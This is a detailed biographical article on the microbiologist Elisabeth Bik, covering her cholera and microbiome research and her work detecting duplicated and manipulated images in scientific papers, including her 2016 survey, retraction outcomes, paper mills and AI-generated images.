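# Elisabeth Bik: from Stanford microbiologist to full-time research-integrity investigator

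## Training, microbiome research and industry, up to 2019

Elisabeth Bik (born 1966) is a Dutch-American microbiologist who searches published scientific papers for duplicated, manipulated and fabricated images. She began in 2014, in her evenings and weekends, and has done it full time since March 2019. Biologists use photographs as evidence, so if the same photograph is used for two different experiments, at least one of the results lacks the evidence shown for it, and other researchers may already be building on that result. In her slides *How I started my science integrity career*, which have figures up to 2025, Bik counted 9,451 problematic articles. By August 2026, according to the tally on her website, Science Integrity Digest, journals had retracted 1,797 papers, corrected 1,321 and issued expressions of concern about 295, at least partly because of her work.

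Many of the images in question are western blots. To make one, a researcher separates the proteins in a sample by size in a gel, transfers them to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. A dark band shows that the protein is present and roughly how much there is. Bands have ragged edges and membranes pick up specks and smears, so two separate experiments should not give exactly the same picture. Presenting the same picture, or part of one, as the result of different experiments is called inappropriate image duplication. The cause may be fraud or a mistake, such as picking the wrong file.

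A reader who spots such a problem can post it on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment publicly on a published paper under a real name or a pseudonym. Only the journal can change a paper's official status, and it can issue three kinds of notice. A correction fixes an error and leaves the rest of the paper in place. An expression of concern warns readers that the paper is in doubt while the matter is unresolved. A retraction tells readers that they should no longer rely on the paper. None of these notices is in itself a finding of research misconduct, which means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, as distinct from honest error.

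### Cholera and hospital microbiology

Bik received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 1996, under Frits Mooi, for research done at the Dutch National Institute for Health. She studied the epidemic strains of *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera. In 1992 a cholera epidemic began in Madras, India, and within a year it had spread across the subcontinent. Microbiologists sort *V. cholerae* into types by the sugar chains on the cell's surface. Type O1 had caused earlier epidemics, but the new bacteria belonged to a previously undescribed type, later named O139. Researchers did not yet know whether a harmless strain had become dangerous or an epidemic strain had changed its surface sugars.

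Bik, Mooi and two co-workers published evidence for the second explanation in *The EMBO Journal* in 1995. They found that O139 had arisen from an O1 strain through horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium takes in genes from a bacterium that is not its parent. The exchange replaced about 22,000 base pairs of DNA with about 37,000, including genes that direct the building of the surface sugars. The next year, Bik, Bunschoten and colleagues reported in *Genetic organization and functional analysis of the otn DNA* that the new stretch lay between two genes that O1 strains also have, much as one would expect if foreign DNA had been inserted into an existing chromosome. The result helps explain why the epidemic struck all age groups, because immunity to O1 gives little protection against a strain with different surface sugars. The Dutch Society of Medical Microbiology gave Bik its award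 for the best doctoral thesis.

From 1997 to 2001, Bik worked at St. Antonius Hospital in Nieuwegein. According to her 2020 curriculum vitae, she set up a unit there to detect infectious agents by their genetic material. She also trained the assistants who ran the tests and advised the hospital's infection-control specialists on how bacterial strains were spreading between patients. One paper from this period, with Bik as second author, describes how staff dealt with an outbreak of *Enterobacter cloacae* in a unit for newborns.

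### The Stanford laboratory

Bik worked in David Relman's laboratory at the Stanford School of Medicine from 2002 to October 2016, first as a postdoctoral researcher and from June 2004 as a research scientist. The laboratory studied the microbiome, the community of microbes living in or on a host. Most of these microbes do not grow readily in a dish, so the older method of culturing them revealed only a small part of the community. Relman's group identified them by sequencing their DNA, using the gene for 16S ribosomal RNA. Every bacterium carries this gene, and its sequence differs enough between species to tell them apart.

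Eckburg, Bik and colleagues (2005), in *Diversity of the Human Intestinal Microbial Flora*, applied the method to three healthy adults. Each gave tissue from six places along the colon during a colonoscopy and a stool sample a month later, for a total of 21 samples. The team copied and sequenced the 16S genes in each sample, and counted sequences at least 99% alike as one type, or phylotype. They found 395 bacterial phylotypes among 13,355 sequences. About 62% of the phylotypes were new, and about 80% came from species that nobody had cultivated. All 1,524 sequences from archaea, a separate domain of single-celled life, belonged to one species.

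Samples differed more between the three people than between sites within any one person. Stool, which researchers had often used as a stand-in for the whole gut, also differed from the gut lining, but the two were sampled a month apart, which weakens the comparison. The team found 395 phylotypes and estimated that further sequencing of the same samples would raise the total to at least 500. A study of three people cannot show what a normal gut contains, and this one listed species without showing what they do. Relman described the work to Chi, in *Diversity in the gut*, as in some ways just a survey asking "who's there?"

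Bik was the second of nine authors. The paper has no author-contribution statement, so her exact share of the work is not on record, but she lists the analysis of gut bacteria among her achievements at Stanford.

Her part in the second study is clearer because she was its first author, a position biologists usually give to whoever did most of the work. In *Marine mammals harbor unique microbiotas*, Bik, Costello and colleagues (2016) analysed 337 samples in a study of 48 bottlenose dolphins and 18 California sea lions, all healthy. The US Navy kept the sea lions and 38 of the dolphins, most of them in netted enclosures in San Diego Bay. The other ten dolphins were wild, and a research team in Sarasota Bay, Florida, caught, examined and released them. Handlers swabbed the animals' mouths and rectums and drew fluid from their stomachs. They sampled the dolphins' airways by swabbing the blowhole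 or signalling the dolphin to breathe out hard onto a filter held above it.

Because the animals live in seawater, the bacteria found in them might simply have come from the water. The team therefore also sampled the water beside each animal at the same time, along with the fish and squid that the Navy animals ate. About 95% of the bacterial types in the water did not occur in the animals, and about the same share of the types in the animals were absent from the water.

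The dolphins in particular carried many unknown bacteria. Their samples contained 30 phyla, the broadest divisions of bacteria, compared with 22 in a human data set of similar size. About 70% of the species-level groups in the dolphins' more detailed sequences had no close published match, but these groups made up only 36% of the sequences, so the new species were mostly rare. Navy dolphins and sea lions had different bacterial communities even though they shared a bay and a diet, which suggests that the host species has a strong influence. When the team compared gut bacteria across 68 mammal species, living in water also appeared to matter, but this finding is less certain than the one about host species because few marine species were available for the comparison.

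### Microbiome Digest, uBiome and Astarte

In May 2014, while still at Stanford, Bik founded Microbiome Digest, a blog that listed new microbiome papers almost daily. A team of volunteers has since taken it over. She received a Stanford Microbiome Pioneer Award for the blog in 2016, and later used its Twitter account, @MicrobiomDigest, to share suspect images with followers, most of whom had come for posts about gut bacteria.

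In October 2016 she left Stanford for uBiome, a San Francisco company that sold microbiome tests. She was its science editor and then its scientific and editorial director. She led the teams that wrote six scientific papers and two provisional patents, worked on a vaginal health test called SmartJane, and helped set up a new production laboratory. In her curriculum vitae, she says she left in December 2018 because of "leadership integrity concerns". She wrote this a year after the company's troubles had become public, and gives no details.

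Those troubles began in April 2019, about four months after her departure, when the FBI raided uBiome. The company went bankrupt and shut down. On 18 March 2021 a federal grand jury indicted its two founders, Jessica Richman and Zachary Apte, on charges including conspiracy to commit securities fraud, conspiracy to commit health care fraud, and money laundering (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *uBiome Co-Founders Charged With Federal Securities, Health Care Fraud Conspiracies*, 2021). The US markets regulator, the SEC (2021), also brought a civil case, alleging that the pair had defrauded investors of $60 million. They later agreed to pay $125,000 each to settle the civil case, according to Law360's *Fecal Testing Startup Founders Reach $250K Deal With SEC*. In December 2025 both founders were living in Germany and still faced the criminal charges and an extradition request,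 according to Bloomberg Law's *Indicted Biotech Execs in Germany Beat US Insurance Case for Now* (2025).

Bik states on her website that prosecutors charged no uBiome employee, that she had no part in the suspected billing fraud, that the FBI never interviewed her, and that she owns no stock in the company. She remains an author on several of its patents.

After uBiome, she was director of science at Astarte Medical in Foster City, California, from December 2018 to February 2019. She coordinated five sites that collected stool samples from newborns for microbial analysis. Some accounts leave out this job. The introduction to *Elisabeth Bik* (2022), an interview in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, has her going straight from uBiome to integrity work. The omission makes her career change look like an escape from a troubled company, when she actually gave up a later job in her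 own field.

### The sideline, and the resignation

By then the sideline was about six years old. In 2013, curious about plagiarism, Bik took a sentence from a review article she had written and searched for it in quotation marks on Google Scholar. She expected to find only her own paper, she said in a 2021 interview, Examine's *Elisabeth Bik, PhD*, but someone else had used the sentence. She started checking other papers for copied text.

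Roughly a year later, this led her to a doctoral thesis with plagiarised passages. While leafing through it, she noticed that the same western blot, recognisable by a distinctive blotch, appeared in different chapters as the result of different experiments, once upside down. Few people read a thesis, but the same thing might be happening in journals, and Bik told Physiology News that she began scanning published papers that evening. She immediately found more cases.

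She was looking at the blot by chance, but her training helped with what followed. She explains in Discover's *Science Sleuth Looks To Expose Research Fraud* that she concentrated on papers with photographic images and on techniques she knew from her own research. The search soon became systematic and grew into a survey of 20,621 papers, which she published in 2016 with the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang. She did all of this in her spare time. *Eye for Manipulation*, a May 2019 profile by Marcus and Oransky, gives her own estimate of about 5,000 hours over five years, or some 19 hours a week on top of a full-time job.

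Bik left paid employment in March 2019 and announced it at the end of April, giving her backlog of research-integrity work as the reason. In *My upcoming year of pro bono research integrity work*, Bik (2019) wrote that she had reported 85 papers and theses for extensive plagiarism and more than 1,200 papers for possible image duplication. Hundreds more were waiting for a first report, hundreds of earlier reports needed following up, and requests for help kept coming in. She also complained that volunteers did most of the detecting, while many journals, authors and institutions took years to act or did nothing, and that other scientists meanwhile went on citing the papers, which carried no warning.

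In later interviews she gave a more personal account. She told Discover that she had realised she talked about image duplication with more enthusiasm than about her job, and decided to quit the next day. She described a more careful decision to Pesquisa FAPESP. She believed she could contribute more to science this way, so she went over the finances and settled on a trial year, with a return to her old job if it failed. The two accounts are compatible if she made up her mind overnight and worked out the finances afterwards. In her announcement, she wrote of "at least" a year and called the step "scary".

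In the announcement, she listed personal attacks and libel suits as risks of the work, along with the harm an accusation can do to innocent people, such as co-authors and other members of the same laboratory. For that reason she meant to stick to facts and write about papers rather than their authors, with one possible exception for authors who use false affiliations or invent co-authors.

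## The survey of 20,621 papers with Casadevall and Fang

Bik did all the searching for the survey herself. Her two coauthors, Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins University and Ferric Fang of the University of Washington, were also journal editors. Fang ran *Infection and Immunity* from 2007 to 2017 and became interested in retractions after he had to retract six of its papers. He began studying the subject with Casadevall, another of the journal's editors. In 2011 they proposed a "retraction index", the number of retractions per thousand papers in a journal, and found that it tended to be higher in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. A year later, with R. Grant Steen, they found that most retractions resulted from misconduct rather than honest error.

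Retractions cover only the cases in which somebody noticed a fault and a journal acted on it. In May 2016 PubMed listed 4,160 retracted publications among more than 24 million, or 0.017%. A rising number of retractions also does not prove that papers are getting worse, since editors may have become more willing to retract. Finding out how common faulty papers are required checking papers that nobody had complained about, which Bik was already doing.

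### The search

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016) covered papers from 40 journals in microbiology and immunology, cancer biology and general biology. Bik, Casadevall and Fang used each journal's search tool to find original research papers from 1995 to 2014 that contained the term "Western blot", and left out any that the journal had already retracted. For most journals they stopped at 40 to 50 papers a year, but PLoS One, then the world's largest scientific journal, supplied 8,138 papers from 2013 and 2014 alone, or 39.5% of the total.

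Bik opened each paper on the publisher's website and looked at every photographic image, including blots, gels, microscope pictures, and photographs of culture plates, plants and animals. She also checked flow cytometry plots, in which each dot stands for a single cell, because these too should show raw data. She skipped bar charts and line graphs, and compared images only with others in the same paper. When something looked odd, she adjusted the colours in Preview, the image viewer on her Apple computer, and used no other software.

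In Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026), Bik said she checked each paper in about a minute because she looked at the images without reading the text. At that speed, 20,621 papers would take about 344 hours, which fits easily within the year or two she remembers spending on the scan.

Casadevall and Fang then independently examined every figure Bik had flagged, and the team counted a paper only if all three agreed. They agreed on 90.4% of the flagged papers, which implies that Bik flagged about 865 and the team dropped about 83.

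### Three kinds of duplication

The team classified a panel as a simple duplication when it appeared twice for different experiments. The most common case involved beta-actin, a protein that cells make in fairly steady amounts. Researchers use its band as a control to show that every lane of a blot received the same amount of sample. In one paper, the team found an identical strip of beta-actin bands used for two experimental conditions. Researchers may legitimately reuse a control in several figures from the same experiment, so the team checked the methods and results before counting such a case.

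In a duplication with repositioning, two images overlap, or one is a shifted, rotated or mirrored version of the other. In one example, two blots were labelled as different proteins from different parts of the cell, but they looked like the same blot shifted by two lanes.

A duplication with alteration involves copied parts of an image, such as a lane, a band or a group of cells. One paper showed a blot of ten protein samples in which the last two lanes seemed to contain the same band. Another showed two flow cytometry plots with regions of identical dots, although the plots represented different experimental conditions and gave different percentages of cells. The journals corrected the paper with the blot and retracted the one with the plots.

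The team did not count splices, where lanes from different parts of a gel stand side by side, or backgrounds that someone had apparently cleaned up. Some journals forbid both practices, but neither necessarily misrepresents the data.

Of the 20,621 papers, 782 (3.8%) contained at least one inappropriate duplication. The team classified each paper by its most serious problem: 230 had only simple duplications, 356 had repositioned images and 196 had altered ones.

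Bik and her coauthors wrote that they could not determine what the researchers had intended. They thought that simple duplications were most likely to be honest errors, although someone who had never run a control might reuse an old one on purpose. They considered repositioning and alteration "somewhat more likely" to result from misconduct, because both would take conscious effort.

In the abstract they went further and wrote that at least half of the problem papers had features "suggestive of deliberate manipulation". They gave no calculation for this. Repositioned and altered images together account for 552 of the 782 papers (70.6%), and altered images alone account for 25.1%, so "at least half" is probably a cautious reading of the 70.6%. The inference of manipulation rests entirely on how the images look. It is weakest for overlapping microscope photographs, because a researcher who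 photographs one slide several times and mislabels one picture will produce an overlap without manipulating anything.

### Years, journals and repeat cases

Bik found no duplications in the 194 papers from 1995, and the rate stayed below 2% until 2002. It jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and remained near or above 4% afterwards. The 16 journals she followed through all 20 years showed much the same pattern, except that their rate fell to 2.2% in 2014. One person had searched all the years in the same way, so better detection by journals could not by itself explain the rise. Bik and colleagues suggested several causes, including image-editing software, stronger career pressure and researchers preparing their own figures instead of using a professional photographer. They also noted that older figures often had a lower resolution, which may have hidden duplications, so part of the rise may be an artefact.

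The rate varied more than 40-fold among journals, from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. PLoS One, at 4.3%, was unremarkable. The *Journal of Cell Biology* had screened the images in all accepted manuscripts since 2002, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), and Bik and her coauthors took its low rate as a sign that screening works. This is plausible, but careless authors may also avoid a journal that screens, and the team did not count how many image panels each journal typically prints. The samples were also small. The 39 journals other than PLoS One contributed an average of 320 papers each, and 0.3% of 320 is about one paper.

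Journals with higher impact factors had somewhat lower rates of duplication, although Fang and Casadevall had found that such journals had higher rates of retraction. Both results can be true if prestigious journals catch more bad images before publication and also attract more scrutiny afterwards.

The team also checked whether duplications appeared in other papers by the same researchers. They took 559 of the problem papers, each with a different first author, and screened 2,425 other papers by their first and last authors. In 217 of the 559 cases (38.8%), they found at least one more paper with duplications. Duplications appeared in 11.1% of the additional papers, nearly three times the rate in the main survey. Either habitual fraud or a laboratory's poor storage of image files would produce this pattern.

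### Objections to the survey

Bik told Retraction Watch that journals rejected the manuscript four or five times. Many people did not believe that one person could scan 20,000 papers, and the authors eventually removed the figure of one minute per paper. They posted the manuscript as a preprint in April 2016, and *mBio* published it that June. Casadevall was the editor-in-chief of *mBio*, so its acceptance there is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by another journal would have been. But the images are public, and anyone can compare them.

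People also asked for the rates of false positives and false negatives. Bik had no good answer, because there was no established test to check her eye against. The unanimity rule gives some protection against false positives, though Casadevall and Fang saw only images she had already marked as suspicious. Nobody re-examined the papers she had passed, so the number of misses is unknown, but Bik says she must have missed a lot. She also ignored graphs, tables and images reused from other papers, so 3.8% probably underestimates the share of these papers with faulty data.

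The survey's rate depends heavily on the journals chosen and on what one counts, so it does not apply to science as a whole, or even to biology. Oksvold had reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, but Bik's team found a rate of 6.8% in 427 papers from the same journals. Many of Oksvold's cases showed the same experiment twice, which does not change the results and which Bik's team did not treat as inappropriate. Bik scanned a further 171 papers in 2018 and found a rate of 15.8%, according to Science Chronicle (2018). *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) found image-related problems in 243 of 608 papers (40.0%) on one type of brain haemorrhage.

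The team compared countries only for PLoS One, because it had an online tool for finding where authors worked. Papers from China had duplications 1.89 times as often as their share of the journal would predict, and papers from India 1.93 times. The ratio was 0.60 for the United States and 0.26 for Japan. These figures cover only 16 months of one journal, and authors who submit there may not be typical of their countries.

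### One journal examines its own papers

A journal can ask authors for their original data, which an outside reader cannot do. *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, published by the American Society for Microbiology, did this on a large scale. It had begun issuing corrections and retractions from a review of its archive by the time Grens's *Journal Cleans Up Image Archives* appeared. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) described the outcome. Bik screened 960 papers from 2009 to 2016 using the same criteria as before, and Casadevall and Fang again had to agree with her findings. Roger Davis, who had edited the journal, used forensic tools from the US Office of Research Integrity to confirm the problems. The office is the federal agency that oversees misconduct cases in government-funded health research.

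Bik, Fang and colleagues found inappropriate duplications in 59 papers (6.1%). The journal corrected 41, retracted five and took no action on 13. In the preprint, they had reported 42 corrections and 12 papers without action. They explained that six of the 12 were more than six years old, past the society's limit for investigations, two came from laboratories that had closed, and correspondence with the authors had resolved the other four.

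The high share of corrections suggests that most duplications are mistakes. Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022), in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, a paper that Bik, Casadevall and Fang co-wrote, reported that the investigators had judged only two of the 59 papers to show an intention to deceive. This is far below the survey's "at least half", although the two figures measure different things. Bik, Casadevall and Fang judged the images by appearance, while the journal heard the authors' explanations and, as Bik said, trusted them when they called a duplication an error. Some deception may have passed as error, and the journal never heard explanations for the oldest cases. Even so, original data should count for more than a figure's appearance. The society's later experience also suggests that most duplications are mistakes. According to *ASM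 incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (2025), the most common causes are placeholder images used twice by accident and control images reused across large experiments.

The study also reported that resolving a problem after publication took an average of six hours of staff time per paper. In a two-month trial, the journal screened 83 accepted manuscripts before publication and found concerns in 12, each of which took about 30 minutes to screen and correct.

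### The estimate of 35,000 papers

The result that made headlines was an extrapolation. In Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring*, Bik explained the calculation. PubMed listed 8,778,928 biomedical publications from 2009 to 2016. If 3.8% had a problematic image, as in the 2016 survey, and 10.6% of those deserved retraction, as in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, then:

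8,778,928 × 0.038 × 0.106 ≈ 35,400

The 10.6% matches five retractions out of 47 papers, the number in the preprint that the journal had either corrected or retracted. The calculation thus leaves out the 12 problem papers on which the journal took no action. Including all 59 problem papers lowers the share to 8.5%, which would give about 28,000. There is some reason to leave out the eight that were too old or came from closed laboratories, since nobody knows how those investigations would have ended. The four that correspondence resolved should stay in, and five of 51 gives about 33,000.

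These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a retraction rate based on five retractions. The authors gave a confidence interval of 1.5% to 19.8% for that rate, and a range of 6,584 to 86,911 papers. The range of papers is wrong because it corresponds to a duplication rate of 5%. At 3.8%, it would be about 5,000 to 66,000.

The 3.8% presents a larger difficulty. Bik defended it as representative because it came from 40 journals with different impact factors. But all the papers in the survey mentioned western blots, and many of the 8.8 million publications in PubMed contain no blots or other photographs. According to Science Chronicle's *About 35,000 papers may need retraction for doctored images* (2018), Bik and her co-authors acknowledged that the estimate might be too high because not all papers have such images, or too low because they had not examined graphs, tables and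 other data. The figure of 35,000 is best taken as a rough indication that far more papers needed retraction than had been retracted. At the time, Retraction Watch's entire database, which went back to the 1970s, had about half that many retractions. Bik told Chemistry World that 35,000 was still "a tiny fraction of the scientific literature", about 0.4%.

### Which papers are most at risk

The survey also gave researchers a rare set of problem papers found without relying on complaints. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, used it with Bik, Casadevall, Fang and others to test common explanations for misconduct. In *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018), they matched each of 346 problem papers from PLoS One with two clean ones, published just before and just after it. They modelled the log odds that a paper contained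 a duplication, log(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of terms for its matched group and for the characteristics of the paper and its authors. The result for each characteristic is an odds ratio, where 1 means no association.

Simple duplications had almost no association with any characteristic examined, as one would expect of random mistakes. Repositioned and altered images did show associations, which supports the idea that some of them were deliberate. The odds of a paper containing either of these two kinds were 4.83 times as high with a first author in India as with one in the United States, and 3.03 times as high with one in China. The odds were also higher in countries that pay researchers cash for publications, and lower in those with legally enforceable national policies on misconduct. Men were no more likely than women to have such papers. Prolific authors were not at higher risk either,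 which is evidence against the popular view that pressure to publish drives misconduct.

Differences between countries were so large, though, that they could have hidden differences between individuals. In the 2022 study, Fanelli and colleagues therefore matched 293 of the problem papers with 586 clean ones whose first authors worked in the same country. In China and South Korea, the two countries in the sample with cash rewards, the risk was highest for productive, frequently cited researchers who were early in their careers and worked at lower-ranked institutions. This pattern was absent elsewhere, where frequently cited authors had a lower risk. The team's preferred explanation is that cash bonuses tempt people who have little to lose. Some Chinese institutions in the lowest tier paid an average of $1,661 for a paper in PLoS One, more than half the average salary of a newly hired professor.

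Cash rewards may not be the cause, since the countries also differ in research training and academic culture, and manipulators elsewhere may be harder to catch. The second study also reused papers from the first, so it refines the earlier result but does not independently confirm it. Nearly half of its problem papers came from China and only ten from South Korea, so the finding about cash rewards is based largely on China.

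### The 782 papers ten years later

Bik reported most of the 782 papers to their journals in 2015. By April 2026, she told Retraction Watch, journals had retracted 177, corrected 256 and issued expressions of concern about 42. The retracted share, 22.6%, is more than twice the 10.6% used in the 2018 estimate. Using the higher figure would raise that estimate to about 75,000, though it would still be doubtful whether the survey's 3.8% applies to all of PubMed. Journals may also have retracted some of the papers for other faults found later.

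Together the three kinds of notice cover 475 papers, or 61%. Some notices took years; one journal retracted a paper in 2024 that Bik had reported in 2015. The other 307 papers still had no notice in 2026.

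## Independent work since 2019: PubPeer, paper mills and AI-generated images

Bik has no employer to assign her cases. She finds some problems while browsing journals and learns of others through tips from people who know a laboratory or have read one of its papers closely.

### From a tip to a retraction

One such tip concerned the laboratory of Khalid Shah, a neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital who develops cell-based treatments for brain cancer. Gerhard reports in *A Science Sleuth Accuses a Harvard Medical School Neuroscientist of Research Misconduct* that by early February 2024, Bik had listed 59 apparent duplications in 29 papers from 2001 to 2024.

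She checks images by eye and with software. She told Retraction Watch that she sometimes sees a problem at once and then runs the paper through two commercial programs, Imagetwin and Proofig. Both compare a paper's images with millions of published ones, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). This makes up for the main weakness of checking by eye, which is that she can compare the panels within one paper but cannot remember the blots in a million others.

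Most of the problems in the Harvard papers were common ones, such as using one photograph of cells or mice to represent two treatments. In a 2022 *Nature Communications* paper, however, two images labelled as brain tumour tissue looked identical to images in a 2010 *PLoS One* paper on head and neck cancer by an unrelated group. The 2010 versions had a higher resolution, so they could hardly be copies of the later ones. Bik then used Google's reverse image search and eventually traced three images to the websites of scientific suppliers. It is less clear who copied whom in these cases, because the suppliers did not answer when Gerhard asked whether they had licensed the images from Shah.

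The next step is a comment on PubPeer. In her guide, *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*, Bik tells readers to mark the suspect regions on the figure, describe what they see and leave out any guess about the authors' intentions. Her own comments are just as dry. One from May 2025, quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts* (2025), uses coloured boxes to mark "unexpected repetitive features in panels B, C, and D" in a paper about rat liver cells. The journal retracted that paper on 2 December 2025. Authors can reply on the same page. When Bik pointed out identical plots in a paper from another Harvard group, its authors answered that a coding error had produced them, The Transmitter reported.

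Bik also advises people to write to the journal's editor. She notes that signed comments carry more weight with some editors but expose the writer to retaliation.

In the Harvard case the response was quick. On 2 February 2024 the editors of *Nature Communications* added a note to the 2022 paper, telling readers that they were looking into concerns about its data. The medical school and the hospital opened an investigation. Mike Rossner, an independent image consultant, agreed that the images Bik had highlighted in the paper appeared to be duplicates, and that someone had cropped many of them or changed their contrast. He also cautioned that a duplication can be a clerical error and that the authors should have the chance to supply the source data. The journal retracted the paper in 2025 (Bhere, Choi and colleagues, *Retraction Note*, 2025), at least eleven months after the first warning.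 A retraction alone does not establish who copied an image or why.

Other editors do much less. In posts from a research-integrity conference in May 2026, Bik (2026) relayed the account of a speaker who had reported 25 papers two and a half years earlier. Journals had retracted 19, corrected one and issued one expression of concern. Some editors had replied only that the authors "confirmed there is no overlap", and took no further action.

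### What the software adds

Imagetwin came out in 2022, and the American Society for Microbiology tried it for a year from March 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* shows how much human checking the software still needs. A specialist looked at every image it flagged, then overlaid the two suspected copies in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other, which leaves identical areas solid black. Only images that failed all three checks went to the ethics staff, who asked the authors for an explanation and, if necessary, the original data.

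The staff found duplications in 248 of the 2,627 accepted manuscripts they screened (9.4%). The society gives the rate as 3.9% and remarks on how well it matches the 3.8% in Bik's 2016 survey, but it divided by 6,416 accepted manuscripts instead of the 2,627 screened. Since Bik's survey covered only papers with western blots, 9.4% is probably the fairer comparison. The higher rate does not show that duplication has become more common, because Imagetwin also finds images reused from other papers, which Bik did not look for in 2016. The society withdrew its acceptance of six manuscripts whose authors could not explain the problem or produce the data.

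### The blog, and who pays

Each PubPeer comment is attached to a single paper, so someone who opens one of the 29 Harvard papers there may not notice the other 28. Bik uses her blog, Science Integrity Digest, to show the pattern across papers. In her post *Problems in Harvard Medical School studies*, she shared a spreadsheet with links to the PubPeer pages and a set of slides showing every problem, and she updated both when she found another problem.

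She also uses the blog to argue with journals. After writing about the high share of papers with image concerns in the journal *Oncotarget*, she accused it of trying to prove the concerns unfounded instead of improving its quality control. Elsewhere on the site, she publishes guides to reporting plagiarism and suspect images. She gets more requests than she can answer, and asks people to post their concerns on PubPeer themselves.

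Bik says almost all the work she posts about is unpaid. Her income comes from consulting for scientific publishers and research institutions, from speaking fees, and from Patreon, a website where supporters pay her directly. The Patreon money is not tied to requests to investigate particular papers. As a consultant, she investigates specific allegations or gives a second opinion, nearly always under a confidentiality agreement.

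Her 2026 disclosures also list free access to Imagetwin, Proofig and the plagiarism checker iThenticate. The journal *eLife* paid her an annual stipend for serving on its ethics committee from 2021 to 2024. Since 2024, an unpaid affiliation with METRICS, a Stanford centre that studies research practices, has given her access to the university's online library. She reports no financial ties to drug or biotechnology companies.

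The confidential consulting is the most awkward of these interests, because readers do not know which publishers pay her and so cannot check whether she treats their journals more gently. The free software matters less, particularly since she has publicly called both image programs unreliable at recognising AI-generated images.

### Why 31% is not an error rate

Two years after she went full time, Bik told Times Higher Education that she had found more than 4,000 cases of shoddy research. Her spring 2026 slides list 9,451 problematic papers, of which journals had retracted 1,682 and corrected 1,256, a combined total of about 31%. By August 2026, the counts had risen to 1,797 retractions and 1,321 corrections.

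The 31% figure doesn't measure how often Bik was right, because most of the other 69% of the papers have had no verdict. A journal may still be investigating, may refuse to look at old papers, or may have taken the authors' word. The share of papers corrected or retracted can also keep rising for years. According to the same slides, journals had corrected or retracted 35% of the 782 papers from the 2016 survey by 2020 and 59% by 2025.

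The 31% is also an imperfect measure of Bik's successes. It counts notices to which her work contributed, so in some cases other people may have supplied the decisive evidence. Her totals cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they do not include how often someone checked the original data behind a figure she had flagged and found the figure to be correct.

### The paper mill of 2020

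Most of Bik's early cases involved one paper or one group of authors. In early 2020 she joined three pseudonymous investigators, Smut Clyde, Morty and Tiger, in tracing more than 400 papers by different authors at different hospitals to what they believed was a single paper mill. Paper mills are businesses that produce low-quality or fake papers and sell authorship of them. Another pseudonymous PubPeer user, Indigofera Tanganyikensis, provided the first clue by noticing that the backgrounds of certain western blots looked alike.

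Science Integrity Digest's *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (2020) presents evidence of a paper mill named after the bands in its blots, which were smooth, evenly spaced and shaped like tadpoles or dumbbells, with none of the usual smears and specks. The strongest evidence was in the backgrounds, where the same pattern of faint marks appeared behind bands that supposedly came from different experiments, in papers from different hospitals. Somebody had apparently pasted the bands onto a stock background or generated them by computer.

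Some of the papers also contained the same oddly shaped flow cytometry plots. Most had titles that followed one formula, and similar bar charts in solid greys with the black bar on the left. These features prove little by themselves. One reader of Bik's blog pointed out that a popular graphing program draws such charts by default, a possibility her post had already allowed for. When another reader asked about a paper with a suspicious title and several first authors, Bik answered that it could not be counted as suspect without the blot pattern or some other image problem.

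According to Bik, the buyers were mostly doctors and medical students in China. They needed a published paper to qualify, but their training left them no time for research, so they paid large sums for a place on the author list. Jining No. 1 People's Hospital in Shandong province accounted for 101 of the papers. These papers came from departments as different as paediatrics and vascular surgery and had few authors in common, which is hard to explain if the hospital's own researchers wrote them. It is still unclear whether anyone performed the experiments. Some mills may run real laboratories and sell the same images to several customers.

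Six journals had published most of the papers, all after peer review. Bik conceded that a reviewer seeing one manuscript at a time can hardly notice that it resembles dozens of others, but she thought the repeated backgrounds within single papers should have been obvious. The journals had also had a warning in 2018, when Jana Christopher, an image-integrity analyst, described the same kind of blots in 12 manuscripts submitted to the journals of FEBS, a European federation of biochemical societies. Most of the mill's papers appeared between 2018 and 2020. ThePrint reported that Christopher and Jennifer Byrne of the University of Sydney published an analysis of 17 papers from the set in the same week as Bik's post. The two teams had reached the same conclusion separately.

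By 2024, Bik put the set at 600 papers. She told AFP that paper mills were thought to produce about 2% of all studies and that the rate was "exploding" because of AI (Lawler, 2024, *Flood of 'junk'*). Her 2026 slides give a higher figure for cancer research, where about 10% of papers look like the work of a paper mill, though this resemblance is a much weaker test than a shared background.

### Images with no second copy

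The investigators caught the 2020 mill because it reused backgrounds. A modern image generator can give every blot a different background, which defeats the method Bik built her career on. She proves duplication by comparing two images side by side, but if a generator has made a new image for each experiment, there is no matching image to find. A fully generated image may also lack the traces that manual editing leaves, such as repeated blocks of pixels.

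Investigators often have only an impression that an image is AI-generated. Bik told Nature that she sees many papers with western blots that do not look real, but "there's no smoking gun", in a remark quoted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*. She said that looking weird is not enough evidence to write to an editor. Investigators can still identify some generated images by a repeated region or a texture too uniform for living tissue. If an author uses the same generated image twice, they can also detect it by checking for duplicates, as they did before AI-generated images.

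She used to be concerned mainly with image editing. In October 2022 she wrote a New York Times essay on doctored photographs, part of which is reproduced in Slashdot's *'Science Has a Nasty Photoshopping Problem'*. She recalled her anger when, in 2014, she found one photograph used for several experiments. She called it "cheating, pure and simple", and explained how a scientist can manufacture proof by editing an image.

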